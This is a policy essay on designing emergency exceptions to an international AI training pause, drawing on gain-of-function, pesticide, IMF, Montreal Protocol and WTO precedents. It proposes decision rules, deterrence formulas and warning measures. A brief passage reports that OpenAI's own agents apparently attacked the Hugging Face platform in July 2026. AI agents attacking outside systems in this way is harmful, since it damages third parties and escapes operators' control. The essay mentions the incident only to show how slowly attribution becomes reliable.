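The order required a replacement policy within 120 days, by early September 2025. The policy appeared on 20 July 2026, more than ten months late. The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for research that meets its definition of dangerous gain-of-function work. Research that might meet the definition goes to an independent review body, which should answer within 90 days where practicable. After consulting the president's science and national security advisers, an agency head may ask for a faster review. To qualify,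 the research must have potential benefits that exceed its potential risks, and it must be either a necessary response to a declared public health or agricultural emergency or critical to national security.

| | 2014 pause | 2025 suspension | 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test | Urgently necessary for public health or national security | None stated | Benefits exceed risks, plus a declared emergency or critical importance to national security |
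| Who decides | Head of the funding agency | Agency heads, who report exceptions to the White House | Independent body advises the funding agency |
| What a successful applicant gets | Permission to continue | An exception to the suspension | A faster review |
| Position in practice | 10 of 21 projects excepted | NIH accepted no requests | Agencies have until January 2027 to issue guidance |

The 2026 arrangement is better suited to an AI pause than the 2014 clause. Under it, an urgent file moves to the front of the queue, but reviewers still have to judge the danger. The agency that wants the research can ask for speed but does not do the review. A request made on health grounds also depends on a public declaration by someone other than the requester, as does American emergency authorisation of medicines.

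Under the national security ground, by contrast, an agency has to show only that the research is critical, not that a threat is close, and outsiders may never learn why the research is critical. The policy also sets no length for a fast review. The 2025 suspension remains in force until agencies have issued their guidance and set up the new reviews.

### What an AI applicant could show within a week

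Many claims of urgency will be about a rival. Amodei, for example, rejects a pause partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". Whatever its merits as a reason against a pause, this argument cannot justify an emergency request, because it would be equally true in any month. The applicant would have to identify a particular rival project and estimate when it would finish.

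The evidence that a rival is covertly training AI would usually be secret. An intelligence service may refuse to show how it found a hidden data centre, since the rival could then block the source. Secret evidence can also be wrong even when the officials presenting it believe it. In February 2003 the US Secretary of State, Colin Powell, told the UN Security Council that Iraq was hiding chemical and biological weapons. The United States sent inspectors after the invasion, and they reported about twenty months after Powell's speech that Iraq had had no stockpiles of either.

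The council can ask the applicant for the parts of its claim that other governments can check without learning the source. The applicant could give the site's coordinates and estimated power use, and other governments could look with their own satellites. Two intelligence services that reach the same conclusion are more convincing than one, provided that they did not rely on the same informant. The council could also ask the accused state to admit inspectors, and a refusal would make the claim more credible. Amodei welcomed the White House's steps to set up an incident reporting hotline with China, and a government could use such a line to ask about a suspicious site, though a denial would prove little.

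Claims that existing models are not good enough need a different check. If the best existing model already solves almost every task in a test, the test cannot show that a new model would do better. This is why METR's warning that its measurements are unreliable for tasks longer than sixteen hours matters here. If the existing model solves none of the tasks, they may be impossible for the new model too.

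The applicant also has a reason to want existing models to fail. A team that hopes to train its own model might write poor instructions for the existing ones, or give them too little time. Independent evaluators should run the tests, using an attack that the applicant's engineers have already analysed, so that everyone knows the right answer. The evaluators could then give the same problem to the developers of the existing models, who want their products to succeed. If a developer also fails, the applicant's claim is much stronger.

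Incident reports become reliable slowly. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR published an independent account on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack ended. A government asking for emergency training on 17 July would not have known who was responsible. If it had blamed a foreign rival, the council would have had no evidence to contradict it.

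An emergency request should therefore avoid depending on who the attacker is. Engineers can confirm within days that an intruder is inside a network and that certain defences have failed, and this is what matters most to the design of a defensive model. For the hypothetical state that wants 5 × 10^24 FLOP, the technical body could expect something like this within a week:

| Claim | Evidence available within a week | What would remain uncertain |
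|---|---|---|
| The harm is real | Network logs, copies of the hostile code, failed services that inspectors can visit | Who is behind the attack |
| It is near | Number of systems failing each day | Whether the attackers will stop or change methods |
| The run would reduce it | A small pilot run | Abilities that appear only at larger scale |
| Nothing safer would do | Tests of existing models, ordinary repairs, disconnecting systems | Whether better engineers could get more from existing tools |
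| The applicant did not cause the rush | Dates of the first warning and of the application | Whether it ignored earlier signs |

The evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest for the third. This is a problem because a council shown dramatic proof of an attack may forget to ask whether training would help.

### A rule for granting a request

Even partial answers can be combined in a simple rule. Let *p* be the chance that the claim is true and *L* the loss from waiting for a full review if it is. Let *H* be the added harm from a short review, which may miss dangers that a full one would catch. Waiting has an expected cost of *pL*, and granting the request now has an expected cost of *H*. The council should grant the request if

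*pL* > *H*

Suppose that waiting would cause 100 units of harm if the emergency is real, and that approving the training after only a short review would add 20 units of harm either way. The council should then approve if it thinks the claim is more than 20 percent likely to be true. At 30 percent, the expected harm from waiting is 30 units, which exceeds the 20 units from approving. If approving after a short review would add 40 units, the council should refuse at 30 percent.

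The rule is stricter than it looks because *p* covers four claims, all of which must be true for the request to have any value: the harm is real, it is near, the run would reduce it, and no safer option would work. If the council were 80 percent confident of each claim, given that the ones before it held, its confidence in all four would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 60 percent for each, it would be about 13 percent, and the request in the example would fail. Whether the applicant caused the rush does not affect *p*, since a self-created emergency may still be real.

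*L* should include only losses that occur during the wait and that the run could prevent. The virus pause shows that the wait may be much longer than the official timetable.

The council can use the same numbers to decide when to spend more time checking. Suppose an investigation of a few days would reveal for certain whether the claim was true. Without it, the council would grant the request and accept 20 units of added harm. If it investigated first, it would accept that harm only if the claim was true, which has a 30 percent chance, so the expected added harm would fall to 6 units. The investigation saves 14 units, minus the expected harm from the delay. Delay does harm only if the emergency is real, so the investigation is worthwhile if those few days would do less than about 47 units of harm in a real emergency, nearly half of the loss from waiting for the full review. The delay might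 do more harm than that in an attack that does most of its damage in the first week, but in most other cases the council should investigate first.

### A rule for deterring false claims

The applicant usually knows better than the council whether its claim is true. If the council grants requests that are only 30 percent likely to be genuine, governments will notice, and more of them will invent emergencies. Then *p*, the probability that a request is genuine, would fall for everyone, including honest applicants.

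Let *q* be the chance that others expose a false claim, *F* the penalty and *G* the gain from getting away with it. A government that lies expects to gain *G* with probability 1 − *q* and to pay *F* with probability *q*. Lying does not pay if

*qF* > (1 − *q*)*G*

If the chance of exposure is 0.2, the penalty must exceed four times the gain to deter a false claim. For example, if the claim were worth $100 million to a government, the penalty would have to exceed $400 million.

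| Chance of exposure | Penalty must exceed | If the applicant keeps the model after exposure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 times the gain | 10 times |
| 0.2 | 4 times the gain | 5 times |
| 0.5 | The gain itself | 2 times |
| 0.8 | A quarter of the gain | 1.25 times |

The last column is more realistic for training. The formula assumes that an exposed applicant loses what it gained, but if nobody can be sure of deleting the weights, a dishonest government keeps *G* whether or not it is caught, and the condition becomes *qF* > *G*. Joint custody of the weights would reduce *G* and therefore the required penalty.

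Improving the chance of exposure is usually easier than raising the penalty. The new virus research policy does both. Researchers must attest in writing whether their work might count as dangerous, and the independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the negative answers each year. If audits always caught false answers and nobody else reported them, the chance of exposure would be at most 0.25 a year, and the penalty would have to exceed three times the gain from a false answer to deter it. Institutions that fail to recognise and report dangerous work can lose their current funding and be barred from federal life science funds for up to five years. For a laboratory that depends on federal grants, that penalty could easily be large enough.

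A council could audit every emergency request, since there would be few of them. Investigators could return after three months, when logs, witnesses and the attackers' later behaviour would give a fuller picture, and publish their findings. Penalties would be the weak point, because a large state cannot be shut out of world trade over a false application and might veto any punishment. The United States and China have the most to gain from a false claim and would be the hardest to punish.

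Heavy penalties would also frighten honest applicants. If a government acting in good faith had a 30 percent chance of being wrong, and investigators had a 20 percent chance of noticing the error, the government would expect to lose 6 percent of the penalty, or $24 million in the example. It might then hesitate to apply during a real attack. The council could avoid this by punishing concealment and invented evidence but not mistakes in an open application. The state would have to hand over its logs at the start, which would make it harder to pass off a lie as an error later.

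### When the possible harm is catastrophic and unknown

Both rules work only if someone can estimate the harm and the gain. This is possible, within limits, for a training run similar to ones many developers have already done. With 2025 methods, the model in the hypothetical request would resemble gpt-oss-120b, which people have been using without disaster.

The first rule does not work for a more capable model. Suppose the expected loss from waiting is 30 units, as before, and a run carries a small chance of a catastrophe with a loss of 1,000,000 units. If that chance is one in a million, *H* is 1 and the council should approve the run. If it is one in ten thousand, *H* is 100 and the council should refuse. The answer changes at about three in a hundred thousand. No test could distinguish between these chances, because a catastrophe that has never happened provides no past cases to count.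 Two honest experts could differ by a factor of a hundred, so the council could get either answer by choosing its expert.

Barnett argues that the field understands AI development too poorly for anyone to know when it will pass a point of no return. He expects the danger to be least obvious in models that can automate AI research, which would also be among the most tempting to build. Reviewers could therefore underestimate *H* most badly in the cases where it is largest. Fouchier made a similar point about viruses in 2014, when he thought comparing risks and benefits numerically would be close to impossible and that "in the end it will still be a judgment call by someone, somewhere".

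The second rule fails too. If a government believes that a model would give it a lasting military advantage, its gain *G* may be larger than any penalty the other members could impose. The members would then have to prevent the run by limiting the chips in the emergency cluster and holding the weights jointly from the first day.

Members could deal with the first failure by setting a ceiling on model size in advance. The council would compare *pL* with *H* for models below the ceiling and refuse larger ones regardless of urgency, because it could not put a believable upper limit on their harm. The ceiling should be near the size of models already widely used and studied, and should fall as training methods improve.

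The objection to a ceiling is that *L* can also be catastrophic. A government facing an epidemic that might kill millions would say that the members were accepting a measurable danger to avoid one they could not measure. That argument is strong if there is good evidence that the run would lead to a treatment in time. The applicant will rarely have such evidence, because a larger model's helpful abilities are as hard to predict as its harmful ones.

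## How temporary exceptions become permanent

A council that approves one emergency run may receive a similar request from the same state a few months later. In the hypothetical case, the attackers might change their methods, so the state would want to train its defensive model further. It could point out that the council had already accepted that there was an emergency and that the site and developer were suitable.

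Renewal usually takes less work than a first approval because the applicant can reuse its old file and the reviewers can rely on their old opinion. Users come to depend on what the exception gives them, and later applicants can cite each grant as a precedent. Often no official is responsible for ending the exception, so it continues until somebody objects.

Temporary exceptions are more likely to become permanent when the ordinary procedure is slow. Suppose an ordinary application takes 10 units of effort and an annual emergency renewal takes 1. An applicant who expects to need the permission for fewer than ten years saves effort by renewing every year and never applying in the ordinary way. If the ordinary application might fail, renewal is attractive for even longer.

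### Pesticides in the European Union

Normally, the EU first approves a pesticide's active substance, the ingredient that kills the pest, after a risk assessment by the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA). Each member state then authorises the products that contain it. Article 53 of Regulation 1107/2009 lets a member state skip these steps for up to 120 days, for "limited and controlled use", if it faces a danger that no other reasonable means can contain. The state decides alone and immediately informs the other member states.

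*Beyond the urgency* (Carisio, Simon Delso and Tosi, 2024) counted 3,173 emergency pesticide authorisations between 2017 and 2021, roughly 600 to 650 a year. It tracked renewals by use, meaning one substance in one country on one crop against one pest. Countries renewed 37 percent of uses in a later year, and 3 percent of uses continued through all five years. About 12 percent of the authorisations ran longer than 120 days. The longest, for a fungicide seed coating in Spain, lasted forty months.

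EFSA's own figure is much higher. In *Emergency authorisations of pesticides and available alternative control methods*, Streissl (2024) reports that 77 percent of the 4,756 authorisations from 2016 to 2023 were repeats, and about 35 percent were for uses repeated over four or more years. Part of the gap may come from how repeats are counted. A use that a country authorises five years in a row is one use but five authorisations. If 37 of every 100 uses were authorised three times and the rest once, 64 percent of all authorisations would be for repeated uses. Streissl's slides do not define the unit counted, so the two figures are not strictly comparable.

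Many of the emergency authorisations targeted long-established pests. About 7 percent were for the spotted-wing drosophila, a fruit fly established in Europe since 2008, and others were for pests known there since the early twentieth century. In *Member States' discretion in emergency pesticide authorisations*, Mattioli cites a study for the European Parliament which found that only 27 percent of the authorisations in 2017 referred explicitly to special circumstances. Some 18 percent mentioned a new or growing pest.

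Most of these exceptions did not involve banned chemicals. In 2021, 62 percent covered a new use of a product the country already authorised, and 17 percent covered unauthorised products made from approved substances. The remaining 21 percent involved substances without EU approval, up from 10 percent a year earlier. *Banned pesticides still in use in the EU*, by the campaign group Pesticide Action Network Europe, reports 236 authorisations between 2019 and 2022 for 14 of the 24 banned substances examined. Nearly half were for neonicotinoids, a family of insecticides that harm bees. Austria granted the most, according to the group's *Banned pesticides still widely used*.

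The pesticide industry and its critics agree that slow approvals are one cause of regular use of the exception. In Krishak Jagat's *CropLife Europe's comment on the ECJ preliminary ruling on art 53* (2023), CropLife Europe, which represents manufacturers, blamed delays in authorising alternatives and said it did not support regular use of the exception. Mattioli also blames the slow ordinary procedure, but adds that EU law does not require the national authorities to be independent and that they rarely publish the applications. Farming and forestry businesses and associations made 38 percent of the requests that led to authorisations in 2017, and pesticide manufacturers and the seed industry made 31 percent. The European Commission can ask EFSA for an opinion within a month and then order a state to change or withdraw an authorisation, but it has seldom used this power.

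### What outside review achieved

In 2020 the European Commission barred Romania and Lithuania from repeating certain authorisations of neonicotinoids. Both countries had repeatedly allowed the substances, and EFSA did not consider this justified, according to Agence Europe's *Bee-killing neonicotinoids*. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2020/152* (2020) barred Romania from granting more authorisations for two of the substances against flea beetles on oilseed rape. Lithuania had defended its authorisations in September 2018, but the Commission did not bar it from repeating them until February 2020. By then, two committees of member states had considered the decision on Lithuania, and neither had delivered an opinion.

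The next review had the opposite result. EFSA's *Neonicotinoids* found that all 17 emergency authorisations eleven countries granted for sugar beet in 2020 and 2021 were justified, either because no alternative existed or because the pests might become resistant to the alternatives. PAN Europe objected that the method gave priority to chemical solutions. The method did require lists of non-chemical options, but they were supplied by the governments defending their own decisions.

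In all 17 cases, EFSA assessed whether growers had an alternative that season. Even if its answers were right, a grower who makes no effort to find an alternative can pass that test every year. For renewals, the Commission's guidance therefore also calls for details of work towards a permanent solution. EFSA stresses the need to move from emergency to regular authorisation, and EFSA (2025) is preparing new protocols to avoid repeated authorisation for the same pest and crop. An AI council should likewise ask a returning applicant what it has done since the last approval to avoid needing another.

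### The ruling of January 2023

In late 2018, a few months after the EU banned outdoor use of the neonicotinoids clothianidin and thiamethoxam, Belgium temporarily allowed both for coating the seeds of sugar beet and some other crops. Two environmental associations and a beekeeper sued in January 2019, arguing that farmers buy coated seeds as a precaution, whether or not insects have appeared. The Belgian court referred questions to the EU's highest court, which answered on 19 January 2023, four years after the case began. The permissions at issue had been for the 2019 season.

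In *Pesticide Action Network Europe ASBL and Others v État belge* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 53 is an exception that courts must read strictly. A state may use it to authorise a substance that merely lacks approval, but not to allow coated seeds that the EU has expressly prohibited after assessing their risks. An AI agreement could draw the same line by allowing emergency requests for runs that are awaiting approval and barring them for others, such as runs above the size ceiling suggested earlier.

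The Belgian court had also asked whether a danger that is "foreseeable, common and even cyclical" can justify an emergency authorisation. The judges decided they no longer needed to answer. Epstein, Chapron and Verheggen (2022) had expected the case to determine what counts as an emergency under the pesticide law, and perhaps to influence other laws, but the judgment did not settle whether a recurring danger qualifies, which is the part that matters most for renewals.

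Governments drew different conclusions from the ruling. Belgium (2023) stopped emergency permissions for seeds coated with five substances but decided it could still let farmers spray leaves with restricted chemicals. France's highest administrative court revoked the French sugar beet permissions for 2021 and 2022, too late to affect either crop (Conseil d'État, *Neonicotinoids*). The UK was no longer bound by such rulings, and four days later it allowed thiamethoxam on English sugar beet for the third year in a row, according to The Wildlife Trusts' *UK government allows 'emergency' use of banned bee-harming pesticide* (2023).

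The English permission did include a useful condition that growers could use the chemical only if a forecast of disease passed a set level. In 2021 the forecast did not pass that level, so growers sowed without the chemical. The UK government finally refused a new permission in January 2025.

Users' dependence was obvious at a February 2023 meeting in Brussels, described in the European Commission's *Informal Technical Meeting on emergency authorisations* (2023). Several governments warned of severe consequences for sugar beet, maize and sunflowers, and one added that Russia's war against Ukraine had made food supplies less secure. The Commission had not reached a final position. In August, PAN Europe (2023) complained that the Commission had still not published one, and Mattioli wrote in 2025 that it had adopted no formal position.

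In May 2026, PAN Europe's *Key lessons from recent EU Court rulings on Pesticide Regulation* (2026) objected that EFSA's new protocols still let governments permit substances with serious safety concerns. The group reads the 2023 ruling as covering any prohibited use. The ruling itself concerns only coated seeds, although the judges' emphasis on health over crop yields supports the broader reading. PAN Europe (2026) also describes a November 2025 judgment on extending old approvals when a review runs late. The court held that extensions may not be automatic, repeated or systematic, and that each may last only as long as the review needs.

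### Emergency exemptions in the United States

Section 18 of the American pesticide law lets the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) exempt a state or federal agency from the ordinary rules in an emergency. Since 2006, an applicant may in some cases renew the exemption for a second and third year by certifying that the emergency continues, without making the full case again. To limit repeated exemptions, the EPA presumes after three years, or five for some crops with public research support, that the applicant has made too little progress towards ordinary registration unless someone has filed a complete application.

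In 2018 the EPA's Inspector General found that the pesticide office had no outcome measures to show how well the exemptions protected health and the environment, and that its controls over its own data were inadequate. In 2019 the Center for Biological Diversity, a campaign group, reviewed exemptions for sulfoxaflor, an insecticide very toxic to bees. It found that ten of eleven states had received them for at least four years running. A month later the EPA replaced the yearly exemptions with ordinary approval for cotton and sorghum, the main crops concerned.

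American presidents can easily renew national emergencies. Under a 1976 law, an emergency lapses after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. The emergency over the Iranian hostage crisis, declared in November 1979, is still in force and was one of more than forty in early 2025. The same law requires Congress to consider every six months whether to end each emergency, but for decades Congress rarely did. A president can also veto a resolution to end one, as Donald Trump did in 2019 after both houses voted to end his emergency at the Mexican border.

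These emergencies are not necessarily abuses just because they are old. Many are the legal basis for sanctions that would lapse if the emergency ended, and some address dangers that have lasted for decades. But a yearly deadline does little to limit an emergency when the person who benefits from the power can renew it with a notice.

### The IMF's exception for Greece

From 2002 the IMF had special rules for loans above its normal limits. One was that the borrower had to be highly likely to sustain its debt. In May 2010 the IMF's staff could not say that Greece met this requirement, but other governments feared that a Greek default would spread to banks and countries across Europe. When the Board approved a loan to Greece of about €30 billion, it also changed the rule so that a country could borrow without meeting the requirement if there was a high risk of "international systemic spillovers".

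The Board had one country in mind but wrote the exception in general terms, and soon used it for Ireland and Portugal. It abolished the exception in January 2016, a month after the US Congress, which had pressed for its abolition, approved an increase in the Fund's permanent resources. The exception lasted more than five years beyond the weekend for which the Board had written it, and ended partly because Congress, an outside body, could bargain with its approval of the increase.

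In March 2023 the IMF's Board changed another rule, allowing full lending programmes for countries facing exceptionally high uncertainty. Two weeks later it approved a loan of $15.6 billion to Ukraine. There were good reasons to help Ukraine, as there had been to prevent a banking crisis in 2010. An AI council would have good reasons for its exceptions too, but in the middle of a crisis it should approve a named run instead of creating a new class of permitted runs.

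### An exception that shrank

By contrast, the Montreal Protocol's exemptions for methyl bromide fell from 13,256 tonnes approved for 2005 to below 100 tonnes a year by the early 2020s. The United States, the largest user, sought no critical-use exemptions for the years after 2016.

Each year, a government generally had to justify its request again to an independent technical panel and show that it was looking for alternatives and trying to get them approved. The parties published the quantities for each country and crop, which made any increase visible. Governments in the EU's pesticide system are also supposed to look for alternatives and report their decisions. The largest difference is that a European government grants its own emergency authorisation, whereas under the Protocol a government had to persuade other governments, some of whose farmers had already given up the gas.

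The decline came partly from better procedures and partly from growers finding other chemicals and methods. No rule could have produced substitutes where none were possible. The decline also took more than a decade, much longer than an AI council could safely wait.

The Montreal Protocol exempts methyl bromide used for quarantine and before shipping goods, mostly to kill pests in cargo, without a cap or a yearly vote. That use has stayed at around 10,000 tonnes a year. The lack of a cap or vote may not be the only cause, since quarantine may be harder to do without the gas than other uses are, but an unlimited exemption clearly gave governments less reason to look for alternatives.

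### The case for an easy route

Strict rules can also destroy an agreement. *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner, 2001) argues that governments cannot foresee every domestic crisis. An escape clause, which lets a government temporarily break a rule without leaving, makes an agreement easier to reach and more likely to last. But using the clause must carry a penalty, or governments would use it even under mild pressure.

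A simplified version shows the range of costs that works. Let *b* be what a government gains by breaking the limit in a given year, *V* the value to it of remaining a member, and *c* the cost of using the escape clause. Without the clause, the government leaves if *b* > *V*. With the clause, it can gain *b*, pay *c* and keep *V*, which is better than leaving if

*c* < *V*

A government will use the clause only if its gain from training, *b*, exceeds the cost of using the clause, *c*. If membership is worth 10 and the gain is 2 in an ordinary year and 15 in a crisis, a cost of 5 works, because the government complies in ordinary years and uses the clause in a crisis instead of leaving. At a cost of 1 it would use the clause every year, and at 12 it would leave in a crisis.

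Trade agreements discourage governments from prolonging temporary exceptions. Under WTO rules, a safeguard tariff can last at most eight years in developed countries, and if it lasts more than a year the government must loosen it in steps. The government must then wait, usually as long as the tariff lasted, before imposing another on the same product. Trading partners can eventually retaliate. As a result, governments use safeguards far less often than anti-dumping duties, which they can renew every five years without a final limit. Tightening one exception may simply move applicants to a less restricted one, and in an AI pause they might relabel an emergency run as safety research.

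The argument for an easy route assumes that the other members can recover from an exemption, and the main objection is that they may not be able to. A tariff that lasts too long raises the price of steel, but the weights of a dangerous model would still exist after the permission expired, so one abused exemption could be enough to defeat the pause.

How often states use the emergency route therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that without the route, a pause has a 3 percent chance each year of collapsing because a desperate state withdraws, and that the route cuts this to 1 percent. Suppose also that each emergency run has a 1 percent chance of producing a model that does irreversible harm. These invented numbers illustrate how the two dangers trade off over twenty years.

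| Emergency runs per year | Chance of collapse or irreversible harm within 20 years |
|---|---|
| No emergency route | 46% |
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 5 | 70% |

With one run a year, the route makes the pause safer. With two, it makes almost no difference, and with five, it is much worse than having no route. If better review cut the danger of each run to 0.1 percent, even five runs a year would leave a total risk of about 26 percent, compared with 46 percent without a route. The case for the easy route is therefore strongest for small runs that use familiar methods and weakest for large new models, where nobody can estimate the danger well enough to fill in the table.

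### When an emergency has become routine

If the same kind of emergency keeps returning, it may be better to write a permanent rule for it. The UN Security Council did this for humanitarian aid. Its sanctions freeze the assets of listed people and groups, and aid agencies worried that paying a local tax or supplier could break the law. Before adopting the permanent rule, the Council spent years dealing with this problem separately in a few countries, such as Somalia from 2010 and Afghanistan from 2021.

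In December 2022, UN Security Council Resolution 2664 exempted payments and goods needed for humanitarian aid and basic human needs from the asset freezes in all UN sanctions regimes. For the sanctions against Islamic State and al-Qaeda, the exemption was first set to last two years, but in December 2024 the Council extended it without an end date. Only the kinds of organisation named in the resolution may use the exemption, and they must make reasonable efforts to limit any benefit to people under sanctions. The UN's humanitarian chief reports to the Council every year.

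The Council chose to make the exemption permanent after a trial period. Aid agencies no longer had to present a long-running need as an emergency in each country. Some of the EU's pesticide exceptions could become ordinary permissions in the same way, since the law already has a simpler procedure for minor uses and most exceptions concern approved substances. Mattioli notes that governments often fail to make this switch.

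An AI council could turn temporary approvals for small corrections to widely used models into a standing exemption, with a limit on FLOP and rules on who may run them. It would have several earlier cases to examine before writing the rule. It should not do the same for large defensive runs just because many states have asked for them, since frequent requests don't show that the runs are safe. If attackers improve every few months, an exemption for "defence against computer attack" could cover almost any model.

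One possible rule would let a council approve two emergency runs for the same purpose within three years. If a third request arrived, the council would have to either write a standing exemption under its ordinary procedure or refuse. A state could describe the third request as a different emergency, so the technical body should compare the model, the data and the system the model will protect, as well as the stated purpose, with those in the earlier requests.

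### Comparing the safeguards

| Safeguard | Where governments have used it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Short time limit | EU pesticides, 120 days | 12% overran, and countries renewed 37% of uses in a later year |
| Yearly renewal by the beneficiary | US national emergencies | More than forty in force in early 2025 |
| Yearly review and a decision by others | Methyl bromide, critical uses | From 13,256 tonnes to under 100 |
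| No total cap | Methyl bromide, quarantine and shipping | About 10,000 tonnes a year, with little decline |
| Rising cost and a waiting period | WTO safeguards | Governments mostly use anti-dumping duties instead |
| Publication of decisions but rarely of applications | EU pesticides | Researchers could count repeats but not check the reasons |
| Outside review after the grant | EU pesticides | Two countries barred, 17 later authorisations upheld, a court ruling after four years |

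Time limits alone have the weakest record. They are worth having because someone has to act to renew a permission, but they need a reviewer who can refuse. The review should happen before the renewal, since EFSA and the European courts mostly judged pesticide permissions after the treated seeds had been planted. For training, the council should treat each new run as a first application and complete the full review of the previous run before considering it. If that review is late, the applicant should wait. Otherwise, the applicant would have as little reason to hurry as drug companies with overdue trials.

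A full review before every renewal would sometimes block a state that really is under attack again. The state could still use the last model it was allowed to keep and retrain that model within the ordinary limits. Members that find this too harsh could allow one renewal on a short review and require the full review after that. They should at least choose a new panel of experts, as with the staged releases.

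A total cap is the best protection against many small renewals. The shared yearly budget of 10^25 FLOP suggested earlier is a cap, but it resets every January, so it would allow 10^26 FLOP over ten years. Members could add a lifetime limit on each state's emergency training. With a limit of 10^25 FLOP, a government could do two runs of 5 × 10^24 and would have to save the second for a serious crisis. Such a limit favours states with many allies, because the allies could apply in turn, so the technical body would have to count a model's training against every state that uses it.

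Rising cost can also take the form of a shrinking allowance. Suppose each further run for the same purpose may use half as many FLOP as the one before:

| Run | Largest size allowed | Compared with the Strict Threshold of 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First | 5 × 10^24 | 5 times |
| Second | 2.5 × 10^24 | 2.5 times |
| Third | 1.25 × 10^24 | 1.25 times |
| Fourth | 6.25 × 10^23 | Below it, so only ordinary approval is needed |

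After three runs the state is back under the ordinary rules, having used 8.75 × 10^24 FLOP. Better training methods could offset the shrinking allowance. If the computing needed for a given ability fell threefold in a year, a second run a year later at half the size would have one and a half times the effect of the first. To halve the effect, the council would have to divide the allowance by six, to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, which is already below the threshold. The state would then get no second exemption, so the members would have to decide in advance how to weigh a real need against a shrinking limit.

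After each emergency training run, a state could be required to place part of its computing under international control for a year. This would also reduce its ability to continue training in secret. It would be fairer and more useful than charging a fee, which would hardly deter a rich government. Fines for dishonest claims serve a different purpose. Taking the same share from every state would be hardest on small states with few chips, so the share should depend on how many chips each state has.

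Publication takes little effort and makes the other safeguards work better. Carisio and colleagues could count renewals because governments recorded each authorisation in an EU database, while the EPA's weak records made the American system harder to judge. Besides the size and purpose of each emergency run, the technical body could publish the permission's expiry date and the number of earlier grants to the same state, neither of which would help an attacker.

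### Two warning measures

Even good rules can weaken gradually as members become used to making exceptions. Two simple measures could warn them. The first is the share of exemptions that states obtain by the emergency route:

emergency share = emergency exemptions ÷ all exemptions for runs above the training limits

The emergency share should count only runs that the pause would otherwise forbid, because including many small runs with ordinary approval would hide a change in the share. Members should also calculate the share in FLOP. If a council granted medical exemptions to eight runs of 1.25 × 10^24 FLOP each and emergency approval to two runs of 5 × 10^24 FLOP each, the emergency share would be 20 percent by number of runs but 50 percent by computing.

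The other measure is the renewal rate:

renewal rate = emergency exemptions followed within 12 months by another for the same state and purpose ÷ all emergency exemptions

The technical body would have to wait a year before it could calculate the renewal rate for any group of exemptions. It should also report the share of purposes that recurred, because two reasonable ways of counting gave 37 and 77 percent for pesticides. A rise in the renewal rate from one year to the next, under the same definition, is more informative than any single value.

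With few cases, both measures will vary widely from year to year. If there are four emergency exemptions a year, one more renewal raises the annual rate by 25 percentage points, but raises the three-year rate by only about eight. Members could therefore use three-year averages and investigate when either measure passes an agreed level. For the renewal rate, one-third would be a reasonable starting point, though nobody has tested such a level for AI. It is slightly below the 37 percent that Carisio and colleagues found for pesticide uses, in a system they describe as "an enduring state of agricultural emergency".

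The two measures also help show what has gone wrong. If the emergency share is high but few exemptions return, the ordinary procedure is probably too slow, and the members should speed it up. If the share is low but most exemptions return, a few states have become dependent on them, and the council should examine their cases one by one. If both are high, the council should stop granting renewals until outside reviewers have examined the whole route. If both are zero, that may be good news, or states may have stopped using the route because it does not work. The technical body could ask governments whether they considered applying and decided against it.
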